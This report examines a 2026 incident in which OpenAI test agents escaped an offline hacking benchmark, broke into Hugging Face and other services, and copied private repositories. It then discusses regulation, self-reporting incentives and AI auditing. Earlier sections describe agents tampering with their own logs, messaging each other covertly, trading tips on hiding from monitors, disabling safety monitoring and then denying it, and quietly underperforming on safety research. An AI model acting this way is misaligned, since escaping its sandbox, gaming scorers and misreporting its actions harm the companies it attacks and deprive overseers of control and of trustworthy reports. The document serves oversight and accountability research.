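In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got online anyway, found login details left exposed there, and reached parts of Hugging Face's live systems, where they read internal data and copied four private code repositories. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The prototype accounted for most of the activity.

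### Who found out first

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in by an autonomous AI system that the company had detected earlier that week. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model the attacker had used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their research systems. They traced it to an ExploitGym run but did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the same storage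 account in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is defensible, because the alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's own tool. But OpenAI did not disclose in the statement that the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, or that separate activity inside OpenAI had triggered it.

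A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. OpenAI's technical report later confirmed the delay in detection. The two accounts differ on when the companies first made contact. Reuters' sources said it was on or around 20 July, three days after OpenAI's enquiry as a customer.

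The companies also date the attack differently, probably because they count different stages. OpenAI's account starts on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet, and dates the break-in at Hugging Face to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's technical timeline runs from 9 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The accounts of the agents' motive conflict more seriously. OpenAI said in July that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. It then invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The researchers found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers, according to Forlini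 (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, and outsiders were able to correct them only because OpenAI shared the transcripts.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had records of trouble well before July. In late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and agents leaving each other messages in a software service on OpenAI's research systems. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop.

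The agents overloaded the service on 4 July and it went down. Staff investigating the next day found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. The public first heard about the outage in August, when OpenAI described it at a security conference (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026).

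OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July about the message board or its significance, although on-call staff had identified it about a week earlier. OpenAI also has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests, according to a company statement quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition campaigning over OpenAI's governance. As at Rite Aid, the logs contained good evidence of a problem, but too few people were looking at it.

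### Why California's law did not require a report

The Next Web noted that the intrusion reportedly did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, and the facts mostly support this. No one has reported that the agents stole a model's weights. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but that is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and neither has been reported. The damage also appears to have been far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

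It is harder to say whether the law's provision on models that deceive their developers applies. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents' efforts included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions". The law excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, but ExploitGym is designed to provoke hacking, so it is doubtful that the exclusion covers falsifying logs.

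Altered logs can mislead staff as well as an automatic scorer, which weakens any argument from OpenAI that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and not its staff. OpenAI could argue more strongly that cheating on a test does not by itself show the higher catastrophic risk that the law requires, although these agents had also attacked another company. OpenAI had to judge these questions first, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning because the state keeps incident reports confidential.

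### What the attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material immediately and warned that a court could penalise it for failing to do so. They did not ask OpenAI to hand over any of the material. They also asked the company to stop running tests of this type until it could show that it could control them.

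A request to preserve records cannot recover anything that went unlogged in May or was deleted in July. For each category, the table shows the part that would exist only if OpenAI had kept it at the time.

| What OpenAI had to preserve | What depends on records kept at the time |
|---|---|
| 1. Material on the intrusion and any other accounts the agents used | The agents' transcripts and OpenAI's network logs, though Hugging Face has its own log of the attack |
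| 2. Material on how OpenAI discovered it | Staff's reasons for acting on an alert or ignoring it |
| 3. Material on the unreleased model | Details of how OpenAI trained it, since the company says it has kept the model itself in restricted storage |
| 4. Internal reviews and public statements | Very little, because OpenAI wrote most of these afterwards |
| 5. Other cases of models using exposed login details | Logs of earlier tests that may have seemed unremarkable |
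| 6. Past and current tests of advanced hacking | The agents' instructions and the settings for each run |
| 7. Earlier break-ins by OpenAI's models | Logs, and any note by someone who recognised a break-in |
| 8. Notes that agents left for later versions of themselves, and OpenAI's response | The notes, and a record of who read them and what they decided |
| 9. Policies and oversight for safe testing | Evidence that staff followed the policies |
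| 10. Concerns and recommendations about safeguards | Anything staff said aloud, unless somebody wrote it down |
| 11. Material on the staff involved | Who was on duty and who approved each run |

Some of this material existed in July. For example, Forlini points out that OpenAI's technical report leaves out the exact prompt that researchers gave the agents. OpenAI must have had the prompt when it ran the test, so it has since either lost it or chosen not to publish it.

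Not For Private Gain writes that OpenAI wiped the message board holding the agents' notes as a side effect of rebuilding the service after the outage. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage when it took that service offline. Both statements can be true if the notes are gone from the working service but survive in the preserved storage. An investigator would need to see that storage to know whether it is complete.

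### What the states obtained

Alabama's attorney general went further than the letter, announcing a subpoena in a press release on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The subpoena, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), contains 16 compulsory requests, many of which repeat the letter's categories.

The subpoena's instructions are unusually well suited to telling missing records from withheld ones. If OpenAI no longer has a document, it must describe the contents and say when and why it lost possession. If somebody destroyed the document, OpenAI must name the person and explain how and why. It must also say so if it has nothing that answers a request. If it withholds a document as legally privileged, it must list the document and give the basis for the claim. Alabama also wants every earlier version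 of each document, and defines the incident partly by OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August, which OpenAI had already updated on 28 and 29 July. Lawyers fix a date this way when they expect a page to change, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

Alabama also wants OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. This would help investigators find witnesses, but employees who expect a prosecutor to see their names may stop putting their concerns in writing, which would leave fewer records for later investigations. The 15 attorneys general had at least demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

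California followed its September subpoena with a lawsuit in November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. The title page cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident.

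According to the complaint, OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are allegations, and OpenAI may have legal objections to the scope of the demands. But METR and Redwood Research had read about 1,300 transcripts by August, so some of the internal records exist. If the complaint is accurate, these two research organisations, which depended on OpenAI's permission, saw far more than a state with the power to compel disclosure.

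Delaware also served an investigative subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. A year earlier, Delaware and California had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring on the condition that a safety committee of its non-profit board kept oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain says the public does not know whether anyone told this committee about the earlier escapes. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions press reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

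### Incidents that outsiders heard about late

Outsiders revealed several facts before OpenAI did, or at about the same time. On 28 July an executive at the hosting company Modal Labs confirmed that OpenAI's agents had hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI updated its statement the same day to say the agents had accessed four accounts on four outside services.

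In a second case, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents spent about two months there exchanging tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents and found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that its staff had found out and shut the agents down. The researchers could work this out because OpenAI did not control the wiki's records.

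Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this does not fully address the accusation about executives. It argued that the case resembled others it had disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer.

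In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The delay may have been due to poor monitoring, if OpenAI missed the breach until it searched its old logs. OpenAI may instead have found the breach earlier and not told the government, in which case better logs would not have shortened the delay.

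### Nineteen published cases

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

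OpenAI was unusually open in publishing these cases. No US law appears to have required it to publish most of them, and several are embarrassing, but other developers can learn from them. However, a company that lists 19 incidents can look more dangerous than a competitor that has had 50 and listed none. Critics who treat every entry as proof of recklessness give developers a reason to publish less.

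But only OpenAI decides what goes on the list. It knows how many candidates there were, how it searched for them and which ones it left out. California's complaint suggests a possible gap, alleging that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This does not show that OpenAI hid 60 incidents, because the company may have given the state a later count or used a broader definition, and one published case could include several losses of control. To compare the figures, an outsider would need the full list of incidents behind the larger figure and OpenAI's rule for choosing which to publish.

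The same caution applies to the dates on the list. A cluster in May and June might mean that the agents behaved worst in those months, or that OpenAI searched those months most carefully after the Hugging Face intrusion. The list is good evidence that these incidents happened, but not that they are becoming rarer.

### The European Commission's questions

OpenAI reported the German wiki case to the European Commission. According to Nolan, the Commission confirmed this to the press in September but would not say when it received the report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the EU's deadline for reporting serious incidents.

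By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed similar breakouts shortly after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

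Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the companies' tests beyond the law's reach. The exemption fits OpenAI's research prototype well, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well if that model was already on sale in the EU when the tests took place. It also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test met that description once it reached other companies' live systems, though OpenAI would reply that it had planned a closed test and the agents broke out.

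If the lawyers are right, the EU's law has a gap similar to California's. The Commission could demand detailed records about a model on the market, but might have no power under the act to demand the logs of a dangerous test run before the model reached the market. OpenAI reported the wiki case, but that does not settle the question, since a company can report an incident as a precaution.

### Evidence that models help to produce

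OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. Astra's drop grew during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

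Models increasingly help produce the records that investigators rely on. Hugging Face used one to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the attack, and OpenAI afterwards used its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems. If a model searches less thoroughly than it could and finds three faults instead of five, staff may honestly report what they saw and still give a false picture of the system. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Hugging Face investigation.

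An open refusal is much easier to deal with than a model that quietly does less. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it switched to a model it could run itself. If a model had quietly done less, its user might not have known there was a problem. One check is to hide known faults in the material and compare how many the model finds when the task is described as safety work and when it is described as something else. Without such a check, a developer's statement that its model looked for problems and found none is weak evidence that there were none.

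## Why the records are missing or prove little

In most of the cases so far, the organisation was the first to decide whether it had to produce a record.

| Case | Who decided whether the rule applied | Record that outsiders wanted | Who could check it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Each employer | A published bias audit and a notice to applicants | Anyone, if the employer had posted them | 18 audits from 391 employers, and no way to tell how many of the others owed one |
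| Nine Dutch government algorithms | The national auditor, which chose them | Proof of safeguards against listed risks | The auditor, using internal documents | Three passes and six failures |
| The Dutch probation service's risk tool | The service, until inspectors disagreed | An impact assessment and tests of the software | The justice inspectorate | No impact assessment for the tool, and swapped formulas that nobody had noticed for about seven years |
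| High-impact AI at US federal agencies | Each agency | Register entries and evidence of safeguards | The public for the entries, official auditors for the rest | Fuller entries at one department, but few results and some deletions |
| Snap's chatbot | Snap at first, then the UK regulator | An impact assessment | The regulator | Four versions that it provisionally found inadequate, then one that met the legal requirements |
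| Rite Aid's facial recognition | Nobody, since no specific rule required tests | Accuracy tests and the outcome of each alert | The Federal Trade Commission | Allegedly no accuracy tests, and no recorded outcome for about two-thirds of alerts over eight months |
| The White House commitments | Nobody, since they were voluntary | Public evidence that companies had kept them | Anyone, from public documents | An average score of 53%, which measures disclosure |
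| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI, reading its own framework | Safeguards, or proof that the model lacked long-range autonomy | California's attorney general, through general powers | No robust test of autonomy, and no court ruling |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | OpenAI, which judged first whether it had to report | Transcripts, logs and a full list of incidents | Two research organisations by consent, states by subpoena | About 1,300 transcripts for the researchers and, by California's account, very little for the state |

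The problem was different in each case. The Dutch police had never checked their forecasts for bias, so they would have had no results to hand over if asked. Some New York employers had paid for audits but kept them private. Snap handed over four versions of its assessment, but they proved little.

Access explains much of the difference in what outsiders could conclude. The Dutch auditors could read internal documents and reach a verdict on every algorithm, but the students in New York could not reach one on an employer that had posted nothing. The Dutch fines agency, which passed the audit, also needed accurate addresses to do its job, so it had its own reasons to keep the agreement and monitoring records the auditors wanted to see.

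### Six causes

Organisations often decide for themselves whether a rule covers them or how risky their systems are, as New York's employers do. The state's own agencies have similar freedom. Only 13 of roughly 100 publicly reported using AI in a way that could "directly impact the public" (Zou, 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*), and the low number raised concerns that the guidelines were too ambiguous. An agency that uses AI to sort letters from the public could honestly answer yes or no. Discretion can also lead to disclosure that nobody required. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

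Suppliers often hold the data, as the Dutch identity office found when it could not say which features of a passport photograph its software used. New York's hiring law puts its duties on employers, but most of them lease their tools. *Null Compliance* points out that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere. Employers and their auditors typically have no direct access to a tool's training data or inner workings. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that weak documentation hides poor labelling and other errors, especially in datasets from outside suppliers.

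Sometimes nobody has measured the outcome. Rite Aid's first facial recognition system, for example, had no way to record whether an alert was correct. An organisation may have overlooked the need to measure an outcome, found it hard to observe, or chosen not to measure it. An employer that never tests its hiring tool has no bad result to publish or explain, and *Null Compliance* warns that such "deliberate ignorance" could make hiring tools look less common and fairer than they are.

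Many logs exist to help developers find faults. In the survey of practitioners, far more organisations kept records to improve performance than to comply with the law. A developer fixing a slow system wants to know how long each request took, and has little use for the reason a caseworker gave for overriding a score. Verma and colleagues report that developers who move quickly between projects tend to see documenting their data as time-consuming and optional.

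Opponents can use a record against the organisation that kept it, and New York employers with poor audit results have reason to fear this. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered employers a safe harbour, a promise that publishing an audit under a local law would not expose them to liability. Even an employer with a good result, such as an impact ratio above 0.8, can still face a discrimination claim. Fear of a record being used in this way can stop an organisation from publishing it, or staff from writing it at all.

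Finally, the enforcer may lack the staff, skills or powers to check, as happened with the same law. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The absence of complaints in the law's early months is therefore weak evidence that job seekers had none.

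The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. Several of these could concern one company, and a potential problem is not a proven violation. But both groups had the same documents, so the difference came from how carefully they read them. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which it could have done without any new powers.

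These causes can operate together, so removing one may achieve little. Even if New York City gained the power to inspect every hiring tool, vendors would still hold the training data, and some applicants' race would still be unrecorded.

### When it pays to report

Suppose a company has broken a rule and nobody outside knows. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when it would own up. If the company reports, it pays a certain penalty, *r*. If it stays silent, the authority examines it with probability *p*. An examination always uncovers the violation, and the company then pays a penalty, *s*, which is at least as large as *r*. A company that cares only about its average cost will report if:

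*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If *s* is $1 million and *p* is 5%, staying silent costs the company $50,000 on average, so it reports only if reporting costs $50,000 or less.

An authority can set the penalty for companies that report their own violations at $50,000. Violators then pay the same on average as before, so the rule deters them just as much, but the authority no longer has to look for them. If 1,000 companies have broken the rule and each examination costs $10,000, the authority saves the $500,000 it would have spent examining 5% of them, less the cost of processing the reports.

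In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority chooses *r*, the penalty for those who report themselves. A company with an AI incident to report would also consider lost customers, lawsuits and political attention. Suppose these bring the total cost of reporting to $5 million. If the chance of detection, *p*, stays at 5%, the penalty for being caught, *s*, would have to be $100 million to make reporting worthwhile, because 5% of $100 million is $5 million. If *s* were $1 million, better detection alone would not be enough, since even a company certain to be caught would lose less by not reporting. California's safety law for frontier developers sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but the other figures here are illustrative.

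This wider version understates the case for reporting, because a company that stays silent can also lose customers and face lawsuits if someone exposes it, and a cover-up may make both worse. Suppose exposure would cost the company $20 million on top of the $1 million penalty. At a 5% chance of exposure, silence costs $1.05 million on average, still far less than the $5 million cost of reporting. Reporting becomes worthwhile once the chance of exposure reaches about 24% ($5 million ÷ $21 million).

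Whistleblowers, such as the OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki, could raise the chance of exposure from 5% to 30%, which would change the company's decision. At 5%, the penalty would have to rise from $1 million to $80 million to do the same. On these figures, protecting whistleblowers could get companies to report without such a large increase in fines, although a company can respond by telling fewer employees.

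The model explains some behaviour better than others. It fits the New York employers that paid for an audit and then declined to post it, because enforcement was weak and a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's penalties. It also fits OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion, if damage to reputation counts too. Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI had good reason to expect someone to trace the attack to its agents.

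It is harder to explain why OpenAI published its list of 19 incidents, when it apparently had no legal duty to publish most of them. The company may have wanted a reputation for candour, feared leaks, or thought that publishing was right. The model treats a company as a single decision-maker weighing costs, so it cannot distinguish a legal department that wants silence from a research team that wants others to learn from a failure. Several New York employers also published audits with low impact ratios, which the model does not predict. *Null Compliance* suggests that companies may do more than a law requires because, among other reasons, they are cautious about what it covers or want to look better than competitors.

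Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that people often fail to report their own violations, and offer three explanations. The reduction in penalty for reporting may be too small. Some violators may know they are especially unlikely to get caught. Others may underestimate the risk or not realise they have done anything wrong. The Dutch probation service did not know its formulas were the wrong way round, so no reduction in penalty could have persuaded it to report them.

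If an organisation has to report only what it knows, heavier penalties for failing to report could make such ignorance more attractive. A separate penalty for failing to test or keep records reduces this problem, because the organisation can no longer protect itself by not looking. US law on hazardous substances takes a related approach. Kaplow and Shavell note that a company can be fined, and its managers imprisoned, for failing to report a spill, apart from any penalty for the spill itself.

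Kaplow and Shavell extended the model to violations of differing severity and found that the authority should be most likely to examine those who report no violation. New York's department seems to have done the opposite. If DLA Piper's description is right, the department reviewed audits that companies had posted, so a company could avoid review by posting nothing.

### Policies kept apart from daily work

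Evidence can be poor even when nobody is calculating costs or hiding anything. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and programmes because society expects them to. A company with a safety department looks responsible to courts, customers and investors, whether or not the department makes anything safer. As a result, the company gains support and is more likely to survive.

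These formal arrangements can interfere with the work. A general rule may not suit a particular case, and different outsiders may demand incompatible things. The organisation therefore keeps the formal structure and the daily work apart, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling". Managers leave the details to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting data that would show how well the work is going. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals count the patients they treat and try to ignore information about how many they cure.

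The arrangement lasts because people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith. Inspections threaten that assumption, so organisations try to keep them rare and ceremonial. Government agencies and accrediting bodies often accept credentials at face value because that is easier than checking them. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this confidence fraudulent, and thought it might even be the best way to get people to do good work under awkward rules.

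This describes the Dutch probation service well. Its impact assessment did not cover its algorithms, and its software did not follow the published formulas, but staff and judges could reasonably assume that somebody had checked. It also describes Snap's early assessments, if its executive was right that the written risk rating for teenagers differed from the one the company had settled on.

Meyer and Rowan's own paper provides the best answer to this account. They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools and government bureaucracies. They expected an organisation to keep its formal structure close to its work when outsiders can easily evaluate the output. Many AI systems have outputs that people can check. A face match is right or wrong, and a driver who receives someone else's traffic fine will probably complain. Organisations that use such systems can avoid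 decoupling, and one that does not count its errors has usually passed up a practical way to measure its performance.

The answer works less well for frontier developers, because there is no agreed test for whether a model would help cause a catastrophe or whether a company's safeguards against that are good enough. Outsiders therefore find it harder to judge a safety framework by its results, and have to rely more on trust in the company.

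### Checks that reassure without testing

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave reasons in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) to doubt that an outside audit would expose decoupling. He published the book after auditing had spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment.

Power argued that an auditor often cannot inspect the work because there is too much of it or only specialists understand it, so the auditor checks the organisation's system of controls instead. Knowing this, the organisation builds controls that are easy to audit, with forms, signatures and written procedures. The audit can then come out well and reassure its readers even if nobody has tested whether the work is good. Power called auditing "an active process of making things auditable" in an earlier essay,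 which Verma and colleagues quote.

Meyer and Rowan explain why an organisation's paperwork might not match its work. Power adds that the auditor can help to maintain that mismatch, as some of New York's bias audits show. In some, for example, an auditor "passed" tools despite missing data on most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an audit that relied entirely on test data and showed every result as green on a green, yellow and red dashboard.

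Power has since qualified the argument. In *The audit society*, a review of the book's central claims, Power (2000) accepted that many of them needed more empirical support and that researchers had yet to show that the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) went further and concluded that auditing does not inherently undermine what it checks and may improve it.

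Several of the cases support this more favourable view. The Dutch inspectors found the probation service's errors by testing its software, and the Federal Trade Commission found Rite Aid's by analysing its alerts. The Dutch Court of Audit mostly examined controls, as Power would expect, yet it still failed six of nine algorithms. An audit is more likely to be a ritual if the auditor never tests the system or analyses its data, and if no result could have made the system fail the audit.

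### Will the gap close with practice?

A more hopeful explanation for the missing records is that organisations are new to AI and may learn to document it as they gain experience. Verma and colleagues point out that auditors of company accounts and health care have established methods and tools, while those who audit AI are still developing theirs. On this view, much of the gap is temporary, and heavy penalties would punish organisations for adopting AI early.

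Snap, the Department of Homeland Security and some Dutch public bodies produced better records after regulators or auditors examined them. In Grant Thornton's survey, companies that had fully integrated AI were far more confident of passing an audit than those still running pilots, though nobody tested whether they would pass.

A case unrelated to AI shows that even a reluctant public body can improve. When the New York City Comptroller followed up an audit of the city's Equal Employment Practices Commission, the commission had implemented all three recommendations, although it had disagreed with two and not responded to the third. It had also audited the 27 city agencies it missed between 2013 and 2016. However, the follow-up found a new compliance problem.

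New York City's oversight of its own AI has improved more slowly. The state comptroller made three recommendations in 2023, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the city's technology office had only partly implemented each of them by April 2026. The office still had to set requirements for approving AI tools, write procedures for checking data quality, arrange monitoring for accuracy and bias, and define acceptable use. It was also still developing its process for assessing risks. Government Technology reports that a separate audit of New York State, covering the years up to November 2024, found central guidance and oversight of agencies' AI "inadequate".

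Three years of partial progress could be a long delay, and the technology changed greatly in that time. But inexperience with AI cannot explain every repeated finding. The Dutch government's poor access control and Rite Aid's failure to recheck its suppliers were long-standing security problems that did not depend on AI.

It also cannot easily explain why some organisations now publish less than they used to, since they have already shown that they can produce the information. Customs and Border Protection deleted safeguard information that it had published, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing figures on the energy used to train its model.

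The evidence suggests that organisations fill some of the gaps in their records, but mainly when outsiders press them to. This is uncertain because outsiders also report the improvements, so these cases would not include an organisation that improved its records without an audit.

Organisations may lack useful records because they are still learning to keep them, or because they fear the consequences of having them. Researchers could test these explanations by putting the same questions to the same organisations for several years, including some that no auditor has visited. If inexperience is the cause, the unvisited organisations should improve too. Researchers could also compare different records within one organisation. Experience should improve all of them, from server logs to error rates for each ethnic group. If only the records unlikely to harm the organisation improve, fear is a better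 explanation.

New York City may soon provide another test. Its enforcement department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and, where appropriate, demonstrations of their tools. If many employers that have used the same tools for years publish audits soon after the interviews begin, growing experience would not explain the timing, although some employers might just have learned about the law. To account for this, the city could send one randomly chosen group of employers a letter explaining the law, and another group the same letter with notice of an inspection. If far more of the second group then published audits, the threat of inspection would explain the difference.

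Researchers would also need to know how long each employer had used its tool, which most of the published audits do not reveal.

### The objection to more paperwork

Many engineers and managers would object that demanding more records produces paperwork without making anyone safer. Staff have limited time, and describing tests leaves less of it for testing. People who expect a hostile reader write defensively. Record-keeping can also make the work itself worse, as the idea of accountability capture suggests. A small team with more than fifty impact assessments to finish, as at one Dutch organisation, is unlikely to do all of them thoughtfully.

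The objection is largely right about documents that describe intentions. Readers learned almost nothing from Snap's one-word risk ratings or the "in-progress" entries from Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Asking either organisation to fill in more fields would probably have produced more uninformative answers.

The objection is much weaker against records of results, because these can come out badly and tell staff what to fix. Several would have been short:

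- For Rite Aid's alerts, a note of whether each match was correct, made by someone who had learned how to tell.
- For the probation service's risk tool, a comparison of the software's scores with hand calculations for a few dozen people, including some in detention and some not.
- For the seatbelt cameras in New South Wales, the share of flagged images that human reviewers reject, and a count of missed offences in a sample of the unflagged ones.
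- For the British benefits model, the outcomes for claimants it flagged and for the control group.

A result improves safety only if somebody acts on it, so the record should also include the decision that followed and the name of the person who made it. An organisation could make room for this by dropping documents that nobody uses, such as forms in which no possible entry would change what anyone does.

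These records still have drawbacks. Staff may tick "correct" because it is the quickest option, and checking unflagged images means keeping pictures of innocent drivers for longer. Having someone else check small samples would reduce both problems.

Developers cannot count catastrophes that have not happened, so they have to rely on tests and near misses, and a near miss is easy to dismiss when nothing has yet gone badly wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board in late June 2026 but advised that the test could continue, and the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the board in early July. A short note telling them of the advice and the reasons for it would have taken a few minutes to write, and would have given them a chance to overrule it before the attack on Hugging Face.

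## What independent auditors would need to see

Better records would not help outsiders much if only the developer could read them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors read a developer's confidential records and publish their conclusions. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a founding member of a forum where organisations that test AI models coordinate on shared standards. Several co-authors work for organisations that already test models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their employers could gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

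In the proposal, an auditor verifies specific claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The auditor also evaluates whether the developer's systems and practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practices. Both tasks require confidential information, so testers who have only the access any customer has are not auditing in this sense, however skilled they are.

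The audits would cover four kinds of risk: people misusing a model, a model behaving in ways nobody intended, theft or tampering, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not cover slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

### Why publishing more is not enough

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of their safeguards secret. Published reports also rarely show exactly how a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or left out a bad result. These gaps limit any score based on public documents. Brundage and colleagues expect confidential information to become more important, partly because developers may use some dangerous models only internally, where customers and independent researchers cannot test them.

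They also argue that auditors should examine the whole company and not just a released model. An auditor can be right about one system and still give readers the wrong idea about the company, which they call an "abstraction error". They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the company's best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere.
- The company changes the system after the audit, for example by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool.
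- Each part of a system is safe separately, but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps.
- The public product is secure but the stored model weights are not, so a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

The intrusion at Hugging Face supports the argument for auditing unreleased models, because most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI prototype. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's released models would not have looked at the prototype or at how staff were testing it.

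Under the proposal, auditors would examine a developer's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Hardware usage records could reveal an undisclosed training run, and interviews could reveal that staff do not fully follow a policy that seems sound as written.

### Four levels of assurance

No audit can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. They roughly estimated the costs in the table.

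| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are mostly true |
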